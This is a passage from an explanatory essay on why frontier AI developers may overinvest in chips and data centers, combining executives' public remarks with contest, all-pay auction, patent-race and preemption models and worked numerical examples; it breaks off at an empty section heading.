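# Why racing firms overinvest in frontier AI and what restrains them

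## The claim that spending too much is safer than falling behind

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training and running these models requires huge numbers of specialized chips, data centers to hold them and power to run them. A company has to order most of this a year or two before it knows how much customers will buy. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which includes Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI) expect their combined capital expenditure to reach as much as $828 billion in 2026. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these firms now means mostly chips, data centers and power supply. The first four are hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest fleets of data centers.

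Since 2024 executives at these companies have defended the spending by arguing that building too little would cost them more than building too much. Economists have long studied rivals who reason this way, and many of their models predict that the rivals' combined spending will use up much of the profit they are competing for. If that happens in AI, it matters to shareholders, and it may also matter to everyone else because a developer in a hurry has less time and money for safety work.

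### What the executives said

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and its subsidiary Google, made this argument in July 2024. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), the Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the hyperscalers might have overbuilt by the following year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", then added "for us here", which limited the claim to Alphabet. He argued that surplus data centers would stay useful for years because Alphabet could use them for Search, YouTube or its cloud business, while failing to be at the front of AI had much worse downsides. He did not quantify either risk.

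In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said in a podcast interview that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). He worried that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, might be possible in three years, and that a company that had built for a slower schedule would miss it.

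By November 2025 Pichai was more guarded. In BBC News' *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'*, he said that the industry can "overshoot" in investment cycles like this one, and he described the moment as "both rational" and having "elements of irrationality". He thought Google could survive a crash, but not without harm. Three months later, his public remarks were much less cautious. Asked on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) what kept him up at night, he named a shortage of computing capacity, which he expected to last through the year. Later in February 2026 he told reporters in India that "the investment makes sense given the economy we are seeing", according to Fortune. In October 2026 Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, gave the most recent version of the argument when she said "By the time you need it, it's too late", as quoted by Lake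 (2026) in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*.

The glut that Sandler asked about had not arrived by early 2026, at least at Alphabet, which counts somewhat in Pichai's favor. This is weak evidence, though, because strong demand can show what underbuilding would have cost but not how bad overbuilding would have been if demand had disappointed.

### Why a lab faces a different risk

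Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI lab that has no search engine or social network to fund it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he described a "real dilemma" because data centers take years to set up and nobody can forecast revenue. He gave an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion, so two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If the company ordered $1 trillion a year of computing capacity to match, and revenue then came in at $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt", Amodei said. Fivefold annual growth would still be extraordinary, but it would bring revenue to only $250 billion.

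So Anthropic buys less than its most hopeful forecast would justify and accepts that it may have to turn customers away. Amodei also said he had the impression that some rivals "have not written down the spreadsheet". That remark is best read as an opinion, because he competes with those rivals and Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, described a rigorous internal process for setting total spending.

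Pichai and Amodei can both be right. Their firms face what operations researchers call the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. If each unit of missing capacity costs a firm *u* in lost profit and each surplus unit costs it *o* in waste, the firm does best to build until the chance that its capacity covers demand equals *u*/(*u* + *o*). If a missing unit costs four times as much as a surplus one, the firm should build enough to cover demand in 80% of cases and expect to have idle machines most of the time. If the two cost the same, it should build enough to cover demand in only 50% of cases.

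Alphabet's *o* is low because it has other uses for a spare data center. A lab that lives on outside capital has fewer such uses, and a bad enough mistake would bankrupt it and wipe out its future profits. Bankruptcy happens all at once, unlike a steady cost per unit, but the risk of it is also a reason to build less. The lab's investors also watch its revenue, and as Amodei noted, a developer without revenue can't raise money or sign for the next year's computing capacity.

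However, the contrast between rich hyperscalers and exposed labs has weakened. In the third quarter of 2026, every company in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than its operations brought in. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, still judged that Alphabet could afford its bets and that many companies with less capital were vulnerable.

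Even a monopolist unsure of its demand could use the newsvendor rule. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, introduced competition when Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of computing capacity would gain a lab much more than $300 billion a year. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel answered. Amodei agreed that there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

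### Too much by whose measure

"Overinvestment" means spending above some benchmark, and people who argue about AI spending often use different benchmarks. A firm overinvests by its own benchmark if it spends more than is best for its own profit, given what its rivals do and what it could have known at the time. The racing firms overinvest as an industry if they spend more than would maximize their combined profit. They overinvest by society's benchmark if the last dollars they spend cost more than they bring to everyone, including customers and bystanders. Pichai's "for us here" limits his claim to his own firm, so it can be true even if the industry overspends badly.

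In economic terms, the *prize* is the present value of the profits that go to whoever wins or leads the race, which counts a dollar expected later as worth less than a dollar now. *Rent* is profit above what a firm needs to cover all its costs, including the cost of capital. A *contest* is a competition in which every entrant pays its costs, win or lose, and spending more raises its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The AI build-out is a contest because a lab that trains the second-best model must still pay for its chips.

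An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. It need not be good for the firms in it. Amodei expects the AI industry to settle into one with three or four developers and moderate profits, much like cloud computing today. Patel objected that the leading labs were losing money. Amodei replied with invented round numbers. A model that cost $1 billion to train might bring in $4 billion and cost another $1 billion to run, a gain of $2 billion, but in the same year its maker spends $10 billion training the next one. The company therefore loses money even though each model is profitable. On this account, the losses end once the cost of each new model stops growing so quickly. Patel answered that a lab that stopped training would lose its margins within months. The main disagreement over rents in AI is therefore whether the developers can all level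 off their spending, since rents will appear only if they do and no developer wants to be first.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that a firm's choice creates for others and that the firm does not count. Amodei described one when he explained how a newcomer with $100 billion would affect an industry of a few firms: "The effect of your entering is that profit margins go down." The newcomer counts its own share of the profits and ignores what the incumbents lose. AI could also create benefits that developers do not count. If it helps to cure diseases, as Amodei hopes, patients will gain far more than the developers collect, so spending that looks excessive to the industry could still be too low for society.

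### Two firms and one market

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100 in profits before the cost of building. Each can build small, at a cost of 20, or big, at a cost of 40. If both build the same size, they split the market equally. If one builds big and the other small, the big builder gets 80 and the small one gets 20. The table shows one firm's profit after costs, for this market and for a market worth only 50.

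| The firm's choice | Market of 100, rival small | Market of 100, rival big | Market of 50, rival small | Market of 50, rival big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build small | 30 | 0 | 5 | −10 |
| Build big | 40 | 10 | 0 | −15 |

In the market of 100, a firm earns more by building big whatever its rival does. It earns 40 instead of 30 if the rival builds small, and 10 instead of 0 if the rival builds big. Both firms therefore build big and earn 10 each, though they would have earned 30 each if both had built small. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has overinvested by its own benchmark, since switching to small would cut its profit from 10 to 0. As an industry, they have overinvested by 40. The waste comes from an externality, since a firm that moves from small to big gains 10 but takes 30 from its rival.

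If the market is half as large, the advice reverses. Each firm does better by building small whatever its rival does, so both build small and each keeps 5. An executive in this market who said that underinvesting was the greater risk would be wrong.

Building big raises a firm's market share by 30 percentage points whatever its rival does and costs an extra 20, so it pays when 0.3 times the market's value exceeds 20, or when the market is worth more than about 67. The result also depends on how much spending shifts market share. If the big builder took only 60% of the market rather than 80%, the market would have to be worth more than 200 for building big to pay. The executives' claim therefore rests on two judgments, that the market will be large and that building the most will win many more customers. They have said much more in public about the first than the second.

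The example also assumes that the size of the market is fixed, which the executives would dispute. If two big builds raised the market from 100 to 150, each firm would end with 35, more than the 30 it gets when both build small, and the industry would not have overinvested. The table also leaves out what customers and bystanders gain from the extra building. Two big builds cost 40 more than two small ones, so if the market stays at 100, the extra building is worthwhile for society only if those gains exceed 40.

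Amodei's point can be added to the same example by making the market's size uncertain. Suppose the market is worth 160 or 40 with equal chances, so the average is still 100. Every profit in the first two columns stays the same on average, and a firm with large reserves should still build big. But if both firms build big and the market turns out to be worth 40, each loses 20. If one of them is a lab with reserves of only 15, it fails in that case, but it would have survived if it had built small, with a loss of 12. Against a rival that builds big, the lab gives up 10 on average by building small and avoids a one-in-two chance of failure. If failure would cost it more than 20 in later profits, it should build small. The richer firm then takes 80% of the market, partly because its reserves could cover the loss if the market turned out to be small.

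### A race or a bubble

In all of these cases the firms know what the prize is worth, or at least the odds. In a bubble, as the term is used here, they misjudge the prize. If two firms build big for a market of 100 that turns out to be worth 50, each loses 15. They have overinvested by their own benchmark as well as the industry's, and better information would have stopped them. It would not stop the race in the market of 100, where both firms build big because they have read the table correctly.

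A crash would not show whether firms had misjudged the odds or had judged them correctly and been unlucky. Firms that correctly judged the odds at 160 or 40 will lose money half the time if they both build big, and their spending will look foolish afterward. Comparing AI with the internet, Pichai told the BBC that there had been "a lot of excess investment" in the internet and that the technology was still profound. Both statements are true, but they don't show whether the investors of the 1990s misjudged the odds or were unlucky.

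Companies can also be in a race and a bubble at the same time. Zuckerberg called it "quite possible" that AI is a bubble but still favored the spending, Molla reported in *Zuckerberg*. These views are consistent if he thinks the prize for arriving first is large enough to justify a high chance of loss. Chris Wood, the global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the prize is smaller than American companies suppose. According to Shontell, he predicted in October 2026 that cheap Chinese models would turn AI models into a commodity, causing massive "capital destruction" in the United States. Porat, however, called it "illogical" to say that a company cannot earn a return when it has more demand than it can serve.

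Her answer weakens the charge of a bubble somewhat, though less than it seems to, because customers can want more than a company can supply this year and still pay much less for it once rivals' data centers open. It doesn't weaken the charge of a race at all, because both firms in the market of 100 sell everything they hoped to sell and still give up a combined 40 of the 60 they could have kept.

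## How much racing firms spend in contest and patent-race models

Real firms can spend any amount, unlike the two firms in the market of 100, which could build only small or big. A firm whose rival builds big may want to build even bigger. How far this escalation goes depends mostly on how strongly spending affects who wins, how evenly matched the firms are and how easily new firms can enter.

### When each dollar buys a chance

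In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock proposed that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if every dollar bought one lottery ticket. If the prize is *V*, the firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, its expected profit is *V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

One more dollar raises the firm's expected winnings by *V* × *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)². The firm should keep spending until that gain falls to one dollar. If *n* equal firms all do this, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x* and total spending is *nx*, so the condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1. Each firm therefore spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize, and together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of it. Corchón proves in *The theory of contests* that this is the only equilibrium.

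With four firms and a prize of 400, each firm spends 3/16 of the prize, or 75. Together they spend 300, three quarters of the prize, and each expects a profit of 25. No firm can do better by changing only its own spending. Raising it to 100 or cutting it to 50, for example, would lower the firm's expected profit to about 23. If all four spent almost nothing, each could expect a profit of almost 100. The last dollar a firm spends raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar, and because the prize is fixed, its rivals' combined expected winnings fall by the same amount.

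Adding rivals to a contest reduces each firm's spending but increases the share of the prize that the industry wastes. Two firms competing for a prize worth 400 would spend 100 each, using up half of its value. Ten firms would spend only 36 each but use up 90%.

A firm's chance of winning may depend more or less strongly on spending than it does in a lottery. Economists model this by raising each firm's spending to the power *R*. Two equal firms each spend *R*/4 of the prize, as long as *R* is no more than 2. In the earlier example, a firm that spent 40 against a rival's 20 took 80% of the market. It got four times the rival's share for twice the spending, which implies an *R* of 2. If those firms could spend any amount, each would spend 50, and together they would use up the whole market of 100. If the firm spending 40 had taken only 60%, *R* would be about 0.58 and the two firms would spend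 about 29 in total. Firms therefore keep less profit when spending has a stronger effect on market share.

For an *R* above 2, the same formula gives total spending greater than the prize, a possibility Tullock took seriously. But a firm that expects a loss can stay out and lose nothing. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) proved that two firms never spend more than the prize on average in equilibrium, whatever the value of *R*.

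That proof assumes that firms judge their own chances correctly, and people in laboratory contests often spend more than the theory predicts. Sekeris (2024), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, studied contestants who overrate the effect of their own effort. If five firms compete for a prize of 400 and each believes its dollars count four times as much as they do, each would spend 100 instead of 64, and their total of 500 would exceed the prize. With only two equal firms, overconfidence lowers spending, because a firm that believes it is already well ahead spends less. A later version, *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), finds that spending peaks when firms overrate their dollars by a factor of *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of firms, and falls with any further overconfidence. This mistake differs from the bubble described earlier because these firms know exactly what the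 prize is worth.

### When the highest spender takes everything

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder wins for certain. It is the limit of Tullock's contest as *R* approaches infinity, and economists use it to model research races in which even a close second earns nothing.

If two firms each value the prize at 100, no pair of predictable budgets is an equilibrium. If one firm were sure to spend 60, the other would spend 61 and win. The first would then want to spend 62, and so on until both were spending close to 100. The likely loser would then do better to spend nothing, the winner could cut its own spending, and spending would start rising again.

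In equilibrium, each firm chooses its spending at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. A firm that spends 30 against such a rival wins 30% of the time, so it expects to win 30 and pay 30. The same is true of every other amount, so neither firm has a reason to change. Each firm spends 50 on average, so their combined spending equals the whole prize on average. The randomness represents a rival's inability to work out a firm's budget in advance.

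This result does not require extra rivals, as the title of Hillman and Samet (1987), *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, suggests. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, showed that however many equal firms compete, their expected total spending equals the prize and each firm expects to earn nothing.

These are averages, and spending in a single race can differ widely from them. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculated that two equal firms will together spend more than the prize is worth in half of all races. The share falls toward 44% as the number of firms grows.

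The result changes a great deal when the rivals are unequal. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one firm and 50 to the other. The weaker firm will never spend more than 50, so the stronger one doesn't need to either. In equilibrium the stronger firm picks an amount from 0 to 50 at random, with every amount equally likely, and spends 25 on average. The weaker firm stays out half the time and otherwise picks in the same way, so it spends 12.5 on average, which brings expected total spending to 37.5. The stronger firm wins three times out of four and expects a profit of 50, while the weaker expects zero. Arye Hillman and John Riley worked out this equilibrium in 1989, and Baye and colleagues later gave a full proof.

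| Expected total spending by two firms | Worth 100 to both | Worth 100 to one, 50 to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest (*R* = 1) | 50 | 33.3 |
| All-pay auction | 100 | 37.5 |

Inequality between firms cuts total spending by a third in the Tullock contest and by almost two-thirds in the all-pay auction. Adding a second weak firm to the all-pay auction does not restore the lost spending. If three firms value the prize at 100, 50 and 50, the total is still at most 37.5, and it drops to about 36 if the two weaker firms behave alike. In the Tullock contest, a third firm facing two rivals that value the prize at 100 does best to spend nothing unless it values the prize at more than 50.

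A difference in ability has the same effect as a difference in how much firms value the prize. A firm that must spend twice as much to reach the same quality behaves like one that values the prize half as highly. So a race among AI developers should destroy the most profit when nobody has a clear advantage. Patel's remark that a lab would lose its margins within months if it stopped training suggests that the leaders are close in technology. Their costs for computing capacity and capital differ more, which should reduce total spending somewhat.

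### Patent races and the cost of staying in

Contests leave out time. In a patent race, firms spend on research, the first to succeed takes the prize, and a prize that comes later is worth less. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, built one of the standard models. Each of *n* identical firms pays a sum *x* at the start, which buys it a hazard rate *h*, meaning its chance per unit of time of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. A firm with a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year would expect to wait five years. The rivals' hazard rates add up to a combined rate *a*. If *V* is the value of winning on the day of discovery and *r* is the interest rate at which firms discount the future, a firm's expected profit is

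*V* × *h*/(*h* + *a* + *r*) − *x*.

The *r* in the denominator lowers the fraction because firms discount a prize they have to wait for. Without discounting, the fraction would be *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is Tullock's lottery with hazard rates in place of dollars.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed the way firms pay. Each firm pays a fixed sum *F* to enter and then spends *x* per year until someone wins, at which point all the firms stop. Expected profit becomes

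(*V* × *h* − *x*)/(*h* + *a* + *r*) − *F*.

This small change reverses one of Loury's main results. In his model each firm spends less when another rival joins, while in Lee and Wilde's each firm spends more. The table shows an example with a prize of 400, an interest rate of 10% and no entry cost. A firm must quadruple its spending to double its hazard rate. Spending 20 gives a rate of 0.2 a year, and spending 80 gives 0.4.

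| Number of firms | Paid up front: each firm's spending | Average wait for discovery | Paid until someone wins: each firm's spending per year | Average wait for discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 1.6 years | 42 | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 42 | 1.2 years | 54 | 1.0 years |
| 4 | 35 | 0.9 years | 60 | 0.7 years |

When firms pay up front, an extra rival lowers the chance of winning that each dollar buys but leaves its cost unchanged, so each firm spends less. When they pay as they go, an extra rival also ends the race sooner, so everyone pays for less time. Each firm then weighs the value of winning now against the value of still being in the race. Still being in the race is worth about 109 with one rival, because the firm has a good chance of winning later, but only about 53 with three. Winning now therefore gains the firm more when it has three rivals, so it spends more. In both models,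 the discovery comes earlier when there are more firms.

Loury's result depends on the firms being alike. A dominant firm, one whose hazard rate exceeds its rivals' combined rate plus the interest rate, would spend more if those rivals grew stronger, even if it paid all its costs up front.

AI developers pay up front for data centers, but they pay researchers and rent some of their computing capacity as they go. A new entrant might therefore lead an established lab to trim its plans for data centers while raising its yearly research budget.

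Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a related model in 1980 that also ties the number of firms to the speed of research through a single investment choice (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). All three models share a limitation that matters for AI. Past research does not improve a firm's current chance of discovery, so no firm can ever pull ahead, as *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out. A firm in these models has no reason to hurry to discourage a rival. Models of investment timing add that reason.

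Loury also found that each firm spends more than would be best for the firms together. If the two firms that paid up front in the example had chosen their spending jointly, each would have spent about 17 instead of 49. They would have waited longer for the discovery but saved enough money to make up for the delay.

### Free entry

Legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 1975 that firms racing for a monopoly spend all the profit it would bring. He reasoned that if ten firms have an equal chance at a monopoly worth $1 million, each will spend $100,000 trying to get it. Under Tullock's formula, each of the ten firms would spend only $90,000, leaving them a combined profit of $100,000. Posner's answer holds if other firms can join whenever there is profit left.

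Corchón adds free entry to Tullock's contest by letting each firm choose between the contest and another business. Suppose the prize is 400 and the other business would earn a firm 25. Firms enter until there are four, at which point each nets exactly 25 from the contest. Together they spend 300 on the contest and forgo 100 in earnings elsewhere, which adds up to the whole prize. If the other business paid only 4, ten firms would enter, spend 360 and forgo 40. A high cost of entry limits the number of rivals, but the entrants bear that cost too, so their total costs still equal the prize.

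Too many firms enter because each decides by the average return to entry, although the marginal return determines whether its entry benefits society. *On the Direction of Innovation* describes the same gap in patent races, where firms keep entering until the average value of entry falls to its cost. By then the last entrant adds less value than it costs, because most of its expected winnings come from lowering its rivals' chances of winning. In Loury's model, if research has economies of scale at first, free entry eliminates profit and leaves each firm too small to research efficiently.

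Entering frontier AI costs billions of dollars, so a handful of firms could earn good profits before another found it worthwhile to enter. Those profits would be rents only if they exceeded what the firms had already spent to reach the frontier.

The rent that firms lose by competing is also not always lost to society. Posner assumed that the money spent on winning produced nothing of value and that firms could buy what they needed at a constant price. If AI developers bid up the price of chips, part of the prize goes to chip makers as profit. This transfer makes the developers poorer but uses no extra resources.

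### When a race spends too little

Racing looks like pure waste in these models mainly because they assume the prize is worth the same to society as to the winner, but inventions are often worth much more to everyone else than to the inventor. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, trace the argument to Kenneth Arrow, who explained in 1962 why markets produce too little new knowledge. An idea is expensive to create but free to copy. Other inventors build on it without paying, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Economists call these benefits knowledge spillovers. Arrow's other reason was that inventors cannot fully insure themselves against failure, since an insured inventor might stop trying.

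If an invention costs 60, brings its inventor 50 and brings customers and imitators another 150, no firm will make it, although society would gain 140. A race can offset this problem by giving each firm an added incentive to spend, because it could take the prize from a rival. But the same incentive draws money into projects that society hardly needs. Bryan and Williams give the example of a heart drug that is only slightly better than existing ones but takes nearly the whole market from them.

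Loury's payoff formula shows when each force wins. Let the invention be worth *S* to society and *V* to the winner, and let the firms pay up front. An extra dollar of research by one firm is worth more to society than it costs only if

*S*/*V* > 1 + *a*/*r*.

If the ratio on the left is smaller, the firms overinvest by society's benchmark. A firm without rivals (*a* = 0) underinvests whenever anyone else gains from its invention. Close rivals can lead a firm to overinvest because they would soon make the discovery anyway, so its extra spending brings society the invention only a little earlier but gives the firm a better chance at the entire prize. In the two-firm example, the rival's hazard rate is 0.31 and the interest rate is 0.10, so the firms spend too much unless the invention is worth about 4.1 times as much to society as to the winner. With four firms, it has to be worth more than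 9 times as much. The condition takes the number of firms as given, and *S* has to include any harm the invention does as well as its benefits.

Measured returns suggest that firms do too little research overall. According to Bryan and Williams, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found in 2013 that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. Jones and Summers put the average social return as high as 67% a year in a simple calculation, and at 20% or more after several corrections. Gilbert's review of work on competition and innovation also reports that social returns exceed private ones.

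These studies are good evidence about research in general but much weaker evidence about AI. They average over many projects that had no close rival, where the condition above is easy to meet. Much AI spending also goes on chips and buildings, and competitors learn less from these than from a new training method. Customers may still gain a lot if that spending makes AI cheaper, so the spillovers could be small while *S* is many times *V*. The models alone cannot settle the question.

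### How the AI race differs from the models

Many people, including Amodei, expect several AI developers to survive. Firms in Tullock's contest spend as much when they share the prize as when one firm wins all of it, because a firm that gets a quarter of the prize for certain expects the same profit as one with a one-in-four chance of the whole prize. Fudenberg and Koh treat the prize as shared in their leading example of an AI race, where firms divide a flow of profits according to how advanced their technology is. Sharing makes the race less wasteful only if market shares respond weakly to spending, meaning that *R* is low.

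Lobbyists seem to spend far less than the favors they seek are worth, which economists call the Tullock paradox. Leppälä (2021), in *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest*, explains it with prizes that several groups can win at once. In his model, spending is low compared with the rents, but total effort and waste are higher than they would be with a single winner. Dickson's explanation is that if contestants care less about each extra dollar the more they win, they will fight less hard, relative to the stakes, for a very large prize. This fits an individual better than a company whose shareholders own many other stocks.

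A growing prize is the executives' best reply to these models, but it may not leave the firms with more profit. Corchón lets the prize grow with total effort. Suppose the four firms compete for the same prize of 400, but every dollar they spend adds 50 cents to it. Each firm now spends 150 instead of 75. The prize grows to 700, the firms spend 600 in total, and each still keeps 25. Spending uses up 86% of the prize, compared with 75% when the prize was fixed. The growth in effect gives each firm a discount on its spending, but competition leads the firms to spend enough more to cancel the gain.

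More generally, Corchón's equilibrium condition implies that the last dollar spent always adds less than a dollar to the prize, so the firms spend more than would maximize their combined profit. In the earlier case, where two big builds raised the market from 100 to 150, the firms avoided this only because they had no third, bigger size to choose. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, equal advances by two AI firms raise both firms' profits and development has no direct cost, so spending cannot use up the prize. The danger in that model is a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

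Contest models also treat all spending as unrecoverable, whereas Pichai argued that Alphabet could put surplus data centers to other uses. Suppose each of the four firms can recover half of what it spends. A dollar of spending then costs 50 cents, and for the fixed prize of 400 each firm spends 150, recovers 75 and loses 75, the same loss as before. Total spending is 600, well above the prize, but the firms lose only 300. When every firm has reusable data centers, they all spend more and each firm's profit stays the same. So the $828 billion that five companies may spend in 2026 can't be compared directly with the profits they hope for, because some of the equipment will keep its value. If demand disappoints and all the firms try to repurpose their chips at once, they will recover less than any of them planned.

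## How early racing firms commit in preemption models

Racing firms can use up the value of the prize by spending too early as well as by spending too much, even if only one of them ever builds anything. Economists call it preemption when a firm acts earlier than would otherwise be best to keep a rival from acting first.

### A prize lost through timing alone

Suppose the first firm to build a new kind of facility gets a prize worth 100 on the day it builds, and any later firm gets nothing. Building costs 200 today, but the cost falls continuously at 20% a year. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. The table shows what the winner earns, in present value, for different building dates.

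| Years from now | Cost of building | Winner's profit in present value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | −100 |
| 3.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 74 | 16 |
| 7 | 49 | 25 |
| 9 | 33 | 27 |
| 12 | 18 | 25 |

A firm with no rival waits about nine years to build and earns about 27 in present value. By then the cost of building is 33 and falling at a rate of about 6.7 a year. The profit from building is 67, and a year's interest on that is also about 6.7, so from then on waiting loses more in interest than it saves in cost.

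A firm with an equal rival cannot wait nine years, because the rival could build slightly sooner and take nearly all of the 27. The firm would then do better to build before the rival, and the two would keep moving their dates earlier until about 3.5 years, when the cost equals the prize. One firm builds then, and neither firm earns anything.

There is only one facility, so nothing has been duplicated, but it cost 100 instead of the 33 it would have cost five and a half years later. That is overinvestment by the industry's benchmark, although neither firm could have done better by changing its own plan.

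The best date for society can be different, because customers benefit from getting the facility sooner. If the facility is worth *W* to everyone together on the day it opens, the best time to build it is when the cost has fallen to a third of *W*. The racing firms build when the cost is 100, which is too early for society if *W* is less than 300 and too late if it is more.

### What the follower keeps

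A firm that comes second in a race usually still gains something. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that can each adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. Each firm sees immediately when the other adopts, and can then choose the best date for its own adoption.

Suppose the costs are the same, but a firm earns 10 a year while it is the only one to have built and 4 a year once both have. The follower waits 13.5 years, until the cost has fallen to about 13, and earns 6.9 in present value regardless of when the leader builds. The leader's profit depends on when it builds, and would peak at 11.7 if it could wait nine years.

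But if leading after nine years earns 11.7 and following earns 6.9, each firm has a reason to start a little before the other. The starting date gets earlier until leading is worth no more than following. In the example, this happens at 6.1 years, when the cost is still 59. Any earlier, a firm would rather let its rival go first. Both firms therefore earn 6.9, because the higher cost of starting early cancels the leader's advantage.

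So rents fall to the follower's level, which is zero only if the follower gets nothing, as in the winner-take-all example. Fudenberg and Tirole proved this for two firms and found that it does not generally hold for more.

If both firms built after 6.1 years, each would lose about 10, so the model needs something that keeps them from building at the same time. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, let firms act only at fixed dates, when they sometimes do build together, and then shortened the gaps between dates. As the gaps approach zero, only one firm builds at the moment when leading and following are equally good, and each firm is equally likely to be the one. Companies that set budgets once a quarter are some way from this limit, so they might still build at the same time.

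Jennifer Reinganum had earlier reached a result more favorable to the leader. In *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), she considered the same trade-off between the profits a firm forgoes by waiting and the money it saves as the technology gets cheaper, but her firms commit to their building dates in advance. Suppose one firm has committed to building after nine years. If its rival built just before then, the first firm would still build on schedule, and the rival would earn only 2.7, less than it would earn by building second.

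| | First firm builds | Its profit | Second firm builds | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates fixed in advance | 9.0 years | 11.7 | 13.5 years | 6.9 |
| Firms free to respond | 6.1 years | 6.9 | 13.5 years | 6.9 |

As Steg points out, a preempted firm in Reinganum's model sticks to its date even though it would be better off postponing, and this protects the leader. A company would find it hard to convince others that it would stick to its date, because everyone can see that it would want to postpone. Signed contracts for chips and power help, but only if the company can't cancel them or resell the capacity.

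Preemption is also less certain when the firms already earn good profits that the new technology would mostly shift between them. Suppose each earns 5 a year now. The first to build would earn 8.5 and push its rival down to 3, and once both had built, each would earn 6. If they race, one builds after about 10 years and the other after about 15, and each ends up with 47 in present value, less than the 50 they would have had if the technology had never existed. If they wait and build together after about 20 years, each gets 50.9, while a firm that built before the other could get at most 50.0. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that waiting to build together can be an equilibrium when the gain from preempting is small. It can't be one in the previous example, where building first would bring a firm 11.7 and waiting together only 6.9.

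### When a lead ends the race

In the models so far, each firm builds only once. Research takes longer, and each firm can see, at least roughly, whether it is ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, analyzes when a lead is enough to make a rival give up.

In the starkest case of a preemption model, a firm's chance of success grows with its experience, research proceeds at one fixed speed, and the prize is large enough to make the race profitable for one firm but not two. A firm that starts even slightly earlier will always be more experienced. If both carried on, this leader would be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever the rival does. The rival would then have to quit and lose what it had spent, so it quits at the start, even if its chance of winning would have been almost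 as good as the leader's.

This changes if the laggard can get ahead, which the paper calls leapfrogging. That can happen when research has separate stages and a lucky laggard finishes one first, or when a firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay. The paper models the delay with a race in steps. In each period, a firm can take one step or pay more to take two, without seeing what its rival is doing in that period.

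In one example, the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 10 and a double step costs 30. If both firms are two steps from the finish, each rushes by taking a double step and has an even chance of winning, so it expects to earn 20. If one is two steps away and the other four, the laggard drops out, and the leader takes two single steps and earns 80, as it would without a rival. When the gap is one step, both firms randomize. If the leader is one step from the finish and its rival two, the rival quits 60% of the time and otherwise rushes, while the leader takes a single step 60% of the time and otherwise rushes. The leader expects to earn 70 and the rival nothing.

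Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion with firms that take turns and can move any distance. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and any effect of competition on it comes only at the start. In their model, being ahead depends on a firm's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, works through a case in which the firms can move very often and have equal discount rates. In that case, if doubling their speed takes four times the spending, a firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up.

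These firms know everything about each other, which makes the results unusually clear-cut. They become less so when the models add luck. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same in a two-stage race, where both firms increase their effort if the follower catches up.

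As in the all-pay auction, firms spend the most when the race is close. In these models, an executive also has good reason to want a lead that makes rivals give up, because the firm could then slow down and still win the prize. A lead of a few months won't make rivals give up if they can still leapfrog the leader. In AI they plausibly can, because a lab can train a better model for months before outsiders know how good it is.

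### Why an incumbent might pay more

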